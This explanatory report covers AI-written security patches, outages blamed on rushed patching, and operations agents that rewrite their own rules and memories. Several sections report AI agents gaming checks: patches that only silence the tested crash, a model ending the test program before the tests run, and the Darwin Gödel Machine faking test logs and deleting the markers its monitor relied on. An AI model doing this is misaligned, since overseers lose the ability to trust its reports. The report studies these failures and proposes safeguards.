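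A patch can also remove the symptom that the test looks for without fixing the fault. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. A compiler translates each mruby program into simpler instructions, and an interpreter carries them out. When a program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, the compiler should pack them into a list. For one kind of assignment, it used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The interpreter handles a count of 15 as a list, so it read a stray value as the list's address. The compiler's mistake therefore caused a crash in the interpreter.

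The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the interpreter, where the crash occurred, that stops the operation if the value is not a list. The crashing input no longer caused a crash, so the patch passed. However, a similar assignment that goes through another part of the interpreter still reads memory it should not. And if the first of the 15 arguments happens to be a list, the new check accepts it. The program then uses that list's contents in place of the 15 arguments and returns a wrong answer with no error. Like the shop's nightly restart, the agent's patch stops the symptom without fixing the cause, but some of the remaining errors are now silent.

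Models can also exploit the tests. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a training run in which a model that had to make all the tests pass learned to end the test program before the tests ran. It also cites a finding that 31 percent of the "passed" patches on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, exploited weak tests.

### How often AI-written patches are wrong

Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it stops the demonstrated attack and passes the functional tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) contrasts this with a *semantically correct* patch, which the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge could identify only by inspecting submissions by hand after the competition.

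Shen and colleagues measured the difference between stopping a crash and fixing the flaw behind it, using 213 flaws in 32 projects written in C and C++. They gave 11 AI agents the code, a crash report and a crashing input for each flaw. The researchers then tested each patched program on other inputs that reached the same flaw, and on harmless inputs, where its output had to match that of a version they had corrected by hand. On average, 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3 percent of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2 percent of the crashes and solved 59.2 percent of the tasks.

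Among Codex's patches that stopped the crash but failed a later check, about half only added a safeguard near the point of the crash. Another agent prevented an overflow in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. Raising the compute budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent.

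These rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. They did so because an older benchmark had become too easy. Codex passed 97.3 percent of that benchmark's tasks, but 22 percent of its patches closely resembled fixes that developers had already published, which the model may have memorised. But the stricter checks also missed some errors. When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed every check, they found that 7.1 percent still left part of the root cause in place.

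Results from the AI Cyber Challenge are similar. Its final lasted about 143 hours and included 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had written for it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the seven systems together correctly patched 43 of them. The systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws in real projects and patched 12. The researchers ran two simpler agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a small agent called MultiRetrieval, on the same 63 flaws and had experts check the patches that passed. The winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), gives comparable counts for its own system.

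| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Correct on closer inspection | Share of passing patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBench, average of 11 agents | 83.1% (original crash only) | 45.3% | 45% |
| PatchBench, Codex | 97.2% (original crash only) | 59.2% | 39% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 flaws | 31 flaws | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 flaws | 33 flaws | 38% |
| Atlantis, the winner | 42 flaws | 31 flaws | 26% |

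Zhang and colleagues, who score submissions, put Atlantis's error rate lower, at about 16 percent, and the runner-up's at 21 percent. The more accurate systems tended to try several crashing inputs, fuzz the program again after patching it, or have a model criticise the patch. These precautions take few resources and seem to have removed a good share of the errors. One system had every patch accepted, perhaps because it filtered strictly, while two others had less than a third accepted after bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

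Some of the wrong patches would have looked fine on a dashboard. One kind limited how many times an endless loop could repeat but didn't fix the condition that should have ended it. Another patch prevented a crash by removing an instruction that released memory, which created a leak like the one in the shop's server. The organisers did not disclose which of Atlantis's patches they had rejected, so even the team that built the system could not tell which 11 were wrong.

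In the study, Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees, and inspecting them took one person-week of expert time. Cheaper or faster models would reduce the fees but not the inspection time.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026), a study of Java patches, suggests why functional tests catch so little. It examined 319 AI-written patches meant to fix 64 flaws. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for preserving the program's functions and 0.251 for fixing the flaw. Just over half used a fundamentally wrong repair strategy, whereas only 13.2 percent failed to compile, an error that a machine detects at once.

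All this is still a large improvement on earlier tools. DARPA's first contest for automatic patching, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in 2016. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes the contest's entrants as fully autonomous but built on rigid, highly engineered procedures. According to research cited in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), automatic tools outside such contests produced a testable patch for only about 20 percent of real vulnerabilities, and about 44 percent of those patches worked, which means the tools fixed roughly one vulnerability in eleven.

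People write incomplete patches too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists three in widely used Python software, including a fix to the PyYAML library that still let attackers run code. Neither PatchBench nor the DARPA final gave its tasks to human programmers, so their figures don't show that AI-written patches are worse than human ones, only that a patch needs a further check after it passes its tests. The number of checks a project needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of patches it receives.

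### More flaws than people can fix

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that AI models found thousands of software vulnerabilities in the months before November 2026, and that administrators therefore have to install patches more often. Most of these flaws presumably existed before anyone looked for them, so the discoveries do not mean that software has become worse.

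Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc (2026) cites in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Microsoft's customers then had to install the fixes.

Volunteer projects have a bottleneck one step earlier, at review. A model can write a fix for a few dollars, but if a maintainer receives twenty patches a week and can check only five, the backlog grows by fifteen every week. If a third of the patches are wrong, the maintainer has to understand each flaw well enough to recognise a bad fix, which takes much of the time that writing the patch would have.

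Large companies can hire more people. Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to help fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other AI models had found. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, disclosed the hiring in an October interview, which Faridi (2026) reported in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*. The contractors joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff. PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the same numbers.

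### The outages of November 2026

In the week after November 12, 2026, several important US systems failed. A Microsoft email outage came first, followed by a nationwide halt to flight departures on Friday, November 13. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo then had trouble with their accounts, and on Tuesday, November 17, a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Several people blamed hurried security patches, but the evidence for this varies a good deal in quality.

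The most specific claim came from the Washington Sun. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The claim is at best second-hand, and Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it. The fact-checking site Crosscheck, in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), rated the claim misleading and the idea of a common cause unproven, arguing that official explanations contradict both.

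The NSA's statement contradicts the Sun's account less than that verdict suggests. It refers to "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Installing patches is an ordinary part of maintenance, so the statement is compatible with the Sun's account but does not support it.

Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in what he called a preliminary assessment that the evidence so far pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems, not malicious activity". IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that his statement gave no technical findings and established no common cause. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for his team went further and linked badly installed patches to the NSA and bank outages. Warner presumably has access to information the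 public lacks, but he was also using the outages to argue for an AI safety bill.

In an interview quoted in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the disruptions to many organisations patching and upgrading old systems at about the same time. He did not tie a particular patch to a particular outage.

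The best evidence about the banks came a week later, on November 24, when Moynihan attributed the recent banking glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching, according to Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Moynihan runs one of the affected banks and spoke on the record. But he also has an interest in this explanation, since customers will forgive an outage more readily if the bank was protecting their money at the time.

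The flight halt seems to have had a different cause. The Federal Aviation Administration reported that excessive data had flooded its network, and its preliminary investigation pointed to two sites. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of them. Patching probably contributed to some of the bank outages and may have contributed to the NSA's. But neither the banks nor the NSA had published outage reviews like the cloud companies', detailing the patch, the system it broke and the sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check whether patching was responsible.

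If patches did cause these outages, the main problem was probably the pace of patching, not the software's autonomy. AI models found the flaws, but at Bank of America thousands of people were working on the fixes. Much of this work is at authority level L1, where software advises and people act. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Taking away the software's permission to make changes would not help that person. An engineer has time to find out what each patch affects when approving five a day, but only about five minutes per patch when approving a hundred.

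### Installing at once or waiting

A company that patches more slowly after such outages leaves known flaws open for longer. Publishing a patch increases the risk to systems that haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff cannot always test every update fully, since attackers may exploit a known flaw in the meantime. He compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse.

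Whether the shop should test a patch before installing it depends on how likely attackers are to use the flaw in the meantime. Suppose the new photo library has a 2 percent chance of breaking the checkout page, which would cost $50,000, and a week of testing would lower that chance to 0.5 percent. Testing then saves $750 on average. If a break-in would cost $1 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening that week, waiting costs $100 on average, and the shop should test first. If attackers are already using the flaw against similar shops and the chance is 1 in 100, waiting costs $10,000 on average, and the shop should install the patch immediately.

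Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so a company that rushes every patch takes on many small risks of an outage for little benefit. It would do better to rush only the patches for flaws that attackers are using or are likely to use soon. This is harder than it used to be, because AI tools can also help attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack. A shop, for example, can usually roll back a bad patch within minutes, but it cannot get stolen card numbers back. That favours speed when a rollback is reliable, especially if the company installs the patch on a few machines first.

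### Machine-checked proofs

A faster check would ease this choice. *Formal verification* mathematically proves that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, including inputs no tester would think of. A small program called a proof checker quickly checks each step of the proof and rejects any that does not follow, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

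Writing formal proofs about code used to be far too slow for everyday patches. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models could greatly reduce this work, since they can write both proofs and code. If a model can write a patch and its proof together, a maintainer no longer has to rely on a sample of tests to check the property the proof covers.

The property may be narrow, however. Suppose a model proves that the shop's photo library, handling one photo at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any photo up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger photos or a server that handles several at once, so it would miss a defect like the one behind Microsoft's email outage, which appeared only under heavy load on machines with many processor cores. The proof also assumes that its description of the programming language and hardware is accurate.

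A program can be free of memory errors and still give wrong answers. Attempting a proof of memory safety would have exposed one weakness in the mruby patch, because the other part of the interpreter could still read memory it should not. But if the agent had added a check to every part, the proof could have succeeded while the program still returned wrong answers. The nDPI patch that deleted a whole feature would be even easier to prove safe, because deleted code cannot cause a memory error. A proof about a library also does not show whether a bank's thirty-year-old payment system can work with the new version.

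A maintainer could ask for a stronger property, such as that the patched program gives the same output as the old one for every input that did not trigger the flaw. This would rule out deleting the feature, but also the correct repair of mruby, which changes some outputs because the old ones were wrong. Someone still has to specify which outputs should change, which requires knowing what caused the flaw.

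## Systems that rewrite their own operating rules

A security patch changes the system that a repair loop maintains, but some loops also change themselves. When the shop's loop restarts server three, the effect ends once the server is running again. If the loop starts restarting servers at 80 percent of memory instead of 85, it has changed one of its *operating rules*, and every later repair will follow the new version. Operating rules are the thresholds, detection rules, runbooks, prompts, stored memories and model weights that determine how the loop behaves.

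A bad repair often shows within minutes, but a bad rule may have no effect until the next incident it applies to, perhaps months later. It can then cause the same mistake every time it applies. Authority levels don't capture this risk well. An L2 agent cannot restart anything, but if it rewrites the runbook that the on-call engineer will follow next month, it affects that engineer's repair.

Companies have good reason to allow such changes, because incidents recur. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 36.2 percent of incidents with a written troubleshooting guide happen at least twice. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an agent that writes its own procedures after each incident. The agent took a median of 282 seconds on familiar kinds of fault, compared with 584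 for the same agent without a memory, but it solved no more of them.

### From thresholds to model weights

Some rules are much easier to review than others:

| What changes | Example at the shop | What a reviewer can compare before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Restart at 80% of memory, not 85% | The two numbers, and the alerts each would have raised on last year's telemetry |
| Detection rule | Also restart if memory rises for 20 hours without falling | A few lines of code, and again the exact difference in alerts |
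| Runbook | Save customers' baskets before a restart | The steps, and a rehearsal of both versions on a test system |
| Prompt or stored memory | A note that checkout failures after a release call for a rollback | The wording, and how often the agent goes wrong with and without it over many runs |
| The agent's own program | New code for reading logs | The code, and the results of both versions on a fixed set of tests |
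| Model weights | Retraining on the past year's incidents | Only behaviour on tests |

The agent that Li and colleagues built changes only operating rules that people can read. It writes its detection rules as short programs, which always give the same result for the same system state, and its runbooks as plain text. It saves both in Git, which keeps every earlier version, so an engineer can see what changed and undo it.

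Prompts and memories are just as easy to read, but their effects are harder to predict. A model may respond differently to the same note at different times, and a stored memory affects the agent's behavior only when the agent retrieves it. Reading a model's weights doesn't help, because retraining can change billions of numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could check.

An agent's program is ordinary code, but one edit can affect everything the agent does. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists systems that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. A reviewer of such a system has to check the edited procedure as well as the changes themselves.

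### How OpsHarness learns from incidents

Huang and colleagues' system, OpsHarness, diagnoses incidents and leaves the repair to others. A *harness* is software that wraps around a general AI agent, here Codex or Claude Code, and gives it knowledge and tools for a particular job. OpsHarness edits a library of workflows, single diagnostic steps, if-then rules and descriptions of analysis tools, but never changes the model or the agent's program. On one test system it built 6 workflows, 19 steps, 21 rules and 11 tools.

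A change to the library goes through six stages:

1. After each incident, a person marks the diagnosis right or wrong and enters the actual root cause.
2. OpsHarness looks for steps that recur in correct diagnoses. In a wrong one, it looks for the first step that conflicts with the confirmed cause.
3. It proposes to add, update or delete particular entries in the library.
4. It applies the proposal to a copy of itself and reruns the incidents that the proposal came from. Accuracy must not fall, the cost in tokens may rise by at most 5 percent, and either accuracy or cost must improve.
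5. It runs the copy on other past incidents, drawn afresh before each round from different dates and types of fault. Accuracy must not fall here either, and the same cost limit applies.
6. If the proposal passes both tests, it goes live. Otherwise OpsHarness revises it, up to three times, and then discards it.

The tests rejected 37 percent of proposals. The design requires no human approval before a new entry takes effect, so humans contribute mainly through feedback at the first stage.

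Across four models and two public benchmarks, a general agent with no harness ranked the correct root cause first in 36.1 percent of cases. OpsHarness reached 41.4 percent with learning switched off and 59.0 percent with it on. The test cases all came later than the cases it had learned from, as they would in real use. On 88 confirmed anomalies from a large cloud provider, accuracy rose from 24 percent with the bare agent to 74 percent with OpsHarness, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of the rest of the harness. On the evidence scale of Zhao and colleagues, the benchmark results are E1 and the production cases are closest to E2, a replay of past incidents.

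The second test was essential. In one variant, the researchers accepted any proposal that helped with the incidents it came from, without trying it on others. Accuracy rose at first, but by the last of twelve rounds it averaged 33 percent, compared with 43 percent for OpsHarness without learning and 83 percent for the full version. In one round, after several failures on network faults, the variant gave network anomalies more weight. This helped with those incidents, but in the next round the variant misdiagnosed processor and memory faults as network faults, although it had previously diagnosed them correctly.

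Both tests still depend on correct feedback. Huang and colleagues describe an incident at the cloud provider in which an engineer blamed a database for slow pages. Half an hour later, coworkers reported that fixing the database had not helped, and the engineers traced the problem to a container whose processor use had jumped from 1.6 to 98 percent. If the engineer had recorded the database as the confirmed cause during that half hour, a system like OpsHarness would have tested its new rules against a wrong answer and could have accepted them.

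The corrected lesson is also incomplete. Restarting the container ended the incident, and six days later the engineer used that experience to quickly find and restart another overloaded container. But the account includes no cause for the overload, so the underlying fault may still be there.

### Wrong diagnoses that become evidence

Suppose the shop's agent again attributes the failing checkouts to yesterday's release. The rollback appears to work, as before, so the agent stores a note to roll back when failures follow a release. The next time the service's memory fills up, the agent retrieves the note and rolls back whatever changed last. The service recovers, and the agent now has two apparent successes supporting a wrong diagnosis.

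Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the agent learns from the record of its actions, and the same error reappears in a new rule. If an engineer deletes the shop agent's note but leaves the records of both rollbacks, the agent can derive the note from them again. The researchers found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, which is weaker evidence than observing the whole cycle in a controlled test.

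The evidence for the individual steps is stronger. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without a memory but then failed with one. A language model attributed 52 percent of these failures to a stored item the agent had followed. In 20 percent the item itself was wrong, and in most of the others the agent misapplied a valid item. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false facts in an agent's memory and found that 80 percent were still there at the end of the dialogue. The agent cited the false record in 97 percent of its wrong answers, so a reviewer who checked only whether each answer had a source would have approved nearly all of them. The planted facts raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when something did.

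Checking records before the agent stores them is only a partial solution. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) concludes that some wrong records will often get in even if people inspect the agent's work.

The form of the memory also matters. Li and colleagues tested an agent on 200 incidents made from injected faults. It diagnosed 72.3 percent correctly without any memory, 65.3 percent when it could look up its raw records of similar incidents, and 43.4 percent when it chose which records to read. It tended to settle on the first past incident that looked relevant and keep pursuing that explanation after the evidence pointed elsewhere. When short procedures and detection rules replaced the raw records, it reached 75.3 percent. But the agent writes a procedure whenever an incident ends with its health checks passing, so it would also write one after the shop's mistaken rollback.

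Wang and colleagues suggest the opposite arrangement, in which the agent keeps the records, works out new guidance for each task and then discards that guidance. With one model on a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate was 70.4 percent for a standard agent without memory, 84.7 percent with stored rules and 96.0 percent with temporary guidance. However, temporary guidance leaves no rule for a reviewer to read in advance, so an engineer would have to run the shop's agent to find out what it would do next time.

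### Agents that weaken their own checks

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The agent cannot change the software that tests each new version on programming tasks and archives the versions that can still edit code. In 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the agent, reports that the agent's language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a test it had never run. The paper also reports that the agent later read one of these invented logs and treated its changes as tested.

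The researchers therefore asked the agent to fix this problem in its own code and devised a score to measure progress. The agent's program added a special marker to its log whenever it used a tool, so a marker in text the model had written meant that the model was imitating a tool. One version of the agent actually reduced the imitation and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, against its instructions. The checking software then found no markers in the model's text and reported no imitation. The edit would have been easy to approve, since its code comments describe it as a move to a more structured log format.

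The agent cheated even though the researchers had hidden the checking software from it, because the check relied on markers that the agent's own program produced. It cheated more often when they did not hide the software. A repair loop at the shop could similarly defeat the recovery check without touching it, by changing the program to stop logging failed payments. In Sakana AI's account, the researchers caught the deception because the archive recorded every change.

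Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve, a tool that improves programs by repeatedly modifying them, may find inputs that earn artificially high scores, and it recommends testing the winning program on data kept out of the experiment. This protects well against a rule that fits only the test cases, but it would not have exposed the missing markers, because they would have been missing on new tasks too. Catching that requires evidence from a source the agent cannot edit, such as the payment company's own count of the shop's completed payments.

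Even an agent that does not tamper with checks may write ones that are too lenient. Li and colleagues had an agent install 11 applications from their source code and decide for itself when each one worked. It declared success every time, but only four applications passed an outside test. When a separate agent wrote the health checks, all 11 passed, but the process took more than twice the time and three times the tokens. In their system, the agent that repairs incidents cannot redefine those checks afterwards.

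### Safety that declines with experience

An agent can also become less careful without any error in its memory or any attempt to cheat. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) named this *misevolution* in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 percent before the tasks to 54.4 percent afterwards, although its model weights had not changed.

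In another of their experiments, software rearranged an agent's workflow to get better results on programming tasks. The new workflow only generated three answers and combined them, yet refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. In models that retrained their own weights, it fell gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer service agent with a memory behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned that refunds earn good ratings. A monthly review could catch a gradual decline early, but a sudden one could happen entirely between two reviews.

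In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the rate on one web test rose from 37 to 51 percent. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 percent, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the longer prompt. The memories described how to complete tasks and contained no refusals. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests as well.

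Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures for reuse. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and has the agent save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs that one too. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures after malicious tasks, and 15 carried the harm into a new session. Learning also made the agents more useful in 15 of the 21, so a company measuring only usefulness would often have seen an improvement.

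These experiments measure obedience to harmful requests, which a repair agent seldom receives, so the percentages don't apply to operations, but the mechanism probably does. A repair agent learns mainly from incidents in which it acted. When an error clears up by itself, the agent has no successful repair to store, so over time its memory will contain many reasons to act and few to wait.

Simple precautions help somewhat. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and refusals recovered from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Mao and colleagues checked each procedure when the agent saved it and again when it retrieved it, which cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent.

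### Fifteen small changes to one threshold

A rule can drift a long way even if a person approves every change. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 payments an hour and an alert goes off when more than 1 percent of them fail. Some alerts are false alarms. After each one, the repair loop proposes to raise the threshold by 5 percent of its current value, and an engineer approves. After n changes, the threshold is

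1% × 1.05ⁿ

and after fifteen it has slightly more than doubled:

| Changes so far | Threshold | Failed payments an hour before an alert | Rise since the last change | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.05% | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.22% | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 9 | 1.55% | 155 | 5% | 55% |
| 15 | 2.08% | 208 | 5% | 108% |

Each approval is reasonable, because the engineer sees a false alarm and a small correction each time. But the process can only raise the threshold. A false alarm wakes somebody, who then wants fewer of them, while an alert that fails to go off leads to no complaint from the engineers and no proposal to lower the threshold.

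Testing each change on recent incidents would not reliably reveal the problem either. A fault that makes 1.5 percent of payments fail would have triggered the original alert, but after the ninth change it triggers no alert. Nobody then opens an incident, so the fault is not among the incidents the shop uses to test the tenth change.

Comparing against a fixed baseline solves both problems. The shop keeps the original threshold on file and lets the loop move the threshold at most 20 percent away from it. The fourth change would bring the total to 22 percent, so the loop has to stop until an engineer reviews it. The engineer can then look at all four false alarms together and may find that the shop is counting mistyped card numbers as failed payments. In that case the right repair is to change the count and return the threshold to 1 percent. The shop should also keep a fixed set of test faults,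 including one at 1.5 percent, and run every new version against all of them.

Rules without a number in them can drift in the same way. Suppose each new rule makes the agent misdiagnose one type of incident in fifty, and the shop tests it on 20 past incidents chosen at random. The chance that the rule affects none of the 20, and so passes, is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. If fifteen such rules pass and each affects different incidents, the agent will misdiagnose about a quarter or more of the incidents it used to get right.

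OpsHarness has a moving baseline of this kind. It compares each proposed change with its current version, which includes every change accepted so far. Fifteen changes that each raised token use by the permitted 5 percent would double it without breaking the limit. This didn't happen in the tests, where OpsHarness used about 106,000 tokens per case, compared with 112,000 for the bare agent.

A fixed baseline becomes outdated. If the shop starts selling in a country where banks reject more cards, 1 percent may no longer be a sensible threshold. Someone then has to set a new baseline and record why. If the baseline is reset after every few false alarms, the shop is back to a moving baseline.

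### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is impractical for AI software that improves with new data, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review.

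According to the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should have three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and states whether people or software will make them and whether all devices will change in the same way.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, what tests a new version has to pass and how users will receive it. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
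- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with one that has none of the changes, and considers the effect of all the changes together.

The last part is a comparison with a fixed baseline, and the law contains another such comparison. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan, so small permitted changes cannot accumulate from one product to the next.

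A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't describe it, if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, or if the change gives the device a new intended use. In a 2019 discussion paper that proposed an early version of the idea, the FDA gave the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detected as many real emergencies. The manufacturer would need a new review to claim that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead.

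The shop could write a similar plan for its payment alert. The plan would let the loop set the threshold anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, provided the new value still catches every fault in the fixed test set. If a test fails, the loop would have to restore the old value. Switching off the alert, redefining a failed payment or editing the test set would fall outside the plan and need a person's approval.

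This works well for thresholds but less well for a system like OpsHarness, which is meant to find rules that nobody has thought of. Its owners could specify in advance what kinds of entry it may add and how it must test them, but not what the entries will contain. The FDA asks for changes specific enough to test individually, and permission to add any diagnostic rule that passes testing would hardly meet that standard.

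Operations teams also lack some of what makes the medical version credible. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer and can act against a device that departs from its plan, whereas a company would usually approve the plan for its own software. A medical device also has a fairly stable task, and its maker can often collect thousands of labelled cases. A company may have records of only a few dozen serious incidents, from a system its developers change every day, so it would have to add new faults to its test set regularly while keeping the old ones that still apply.

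## What people stop understanding when repair is automatic

To write a change plan for its payment alert, the shop needs someone who knows which faults belong in the test set and what each of the loop's rules is for. Engineers used to pick up that knowledge by repairing the system themselves. When software takes over the repairs, they can lose four things:

- **Knowing that a fault exists.** The nightly restart clears the memory, so nobody hears of the leak.
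- **Knowing why a rule is there.** A new engineer finds the restart in the schedule and can't tell whether it is safe to delete.
- **Being able to predict the system.** Nobody foresees that double traffic in December will fill the memory by six in the evening.
- **Practice in repairing it.** When the restart is no longer enough, the engineer on call has never traced a memory problem on these servers.

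People can lose one kind of understanding and keep the others. The administrator who wrote the script knew about the leak and why the script was there, but might have been slow to find a second leak after two years away from the servers. An engineer who restarts the servers by hand every night stays in practice at restarting them but learns nothing about the abandoned baskets.

### Faults that automation hides

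Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before large online services existed. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left operators with the rest, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

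Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating, so the crew did not know the engine was failing until the autopilot stopped. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

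A repair loop can hide the shop's leak in the same way. If it restarts a server whenever memory reaches 85 percent, memory never goes much higher, even in December, and an alert on memory use never fires. But the number of restarts doubles when traffic does. Bainbridge recommended that automation also monitor whatever it controls for unusual movements. The simplest version for a repair loop is an alert on how often it acts.

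Asking people to watch more closely would not help much. Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also cannot check automated decisions in real time, because companies install automation to decide faster than a person can and to take more into account.

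AI agents don't get bored, and some companies now use them for this kind of watching. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, quotes an Anthropic team that assigned a separate Claude to each component of its source control system. These "superfans" search telemetry and logs for anything strange, and the team writes that they detect subtle and novel problems its ordinary alerts miss. That is encouraging, but the team doesn't say how many problems they caught or missed. Congdon also observes that as companies ship more code, their engineers have read less and less of it. An engineer may then receive a correct warning about a component without knowing what the component does.

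### Rules whose reasons nobody remembers

Suppose the shop's loop waits ninety seconds between restarts. An engineer who wants faster recovery sees no purpose in the wait and removes it. At the next incident, four servers restart together and reconnect to the card payment provider at once, and the provider blocks the shop for opening too many connections. The administrator had added the wait after a phone call with the provider, but the code's history shows only when it was added, not the reason.

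In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this kind of knowledge is the main product of programming, and that code and documentation are secondary. He said programmers build a "theory" of how their program deals with some part of the world. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify how it is written, and see how a change would fit in.

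In the first of Naur's two cases, a team extended another team's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Although the team had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and access to the original programmers, it proposed several major changes that would have wrecked the design. The original programmers spotted the problems at once. About ten years later, after other people had taken over the compiler without such advice, additions of many kinds had made its original structure useless.

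The second case is closer to incident work. A company sold a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the company, but regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced programmers could easily solve.

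Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone needs to change it. The shop's restart script is dead in this sense. Naur also held that nobody can rebuild a theory from documentation alone, but his cases show only that the documents those teams had were not enough.

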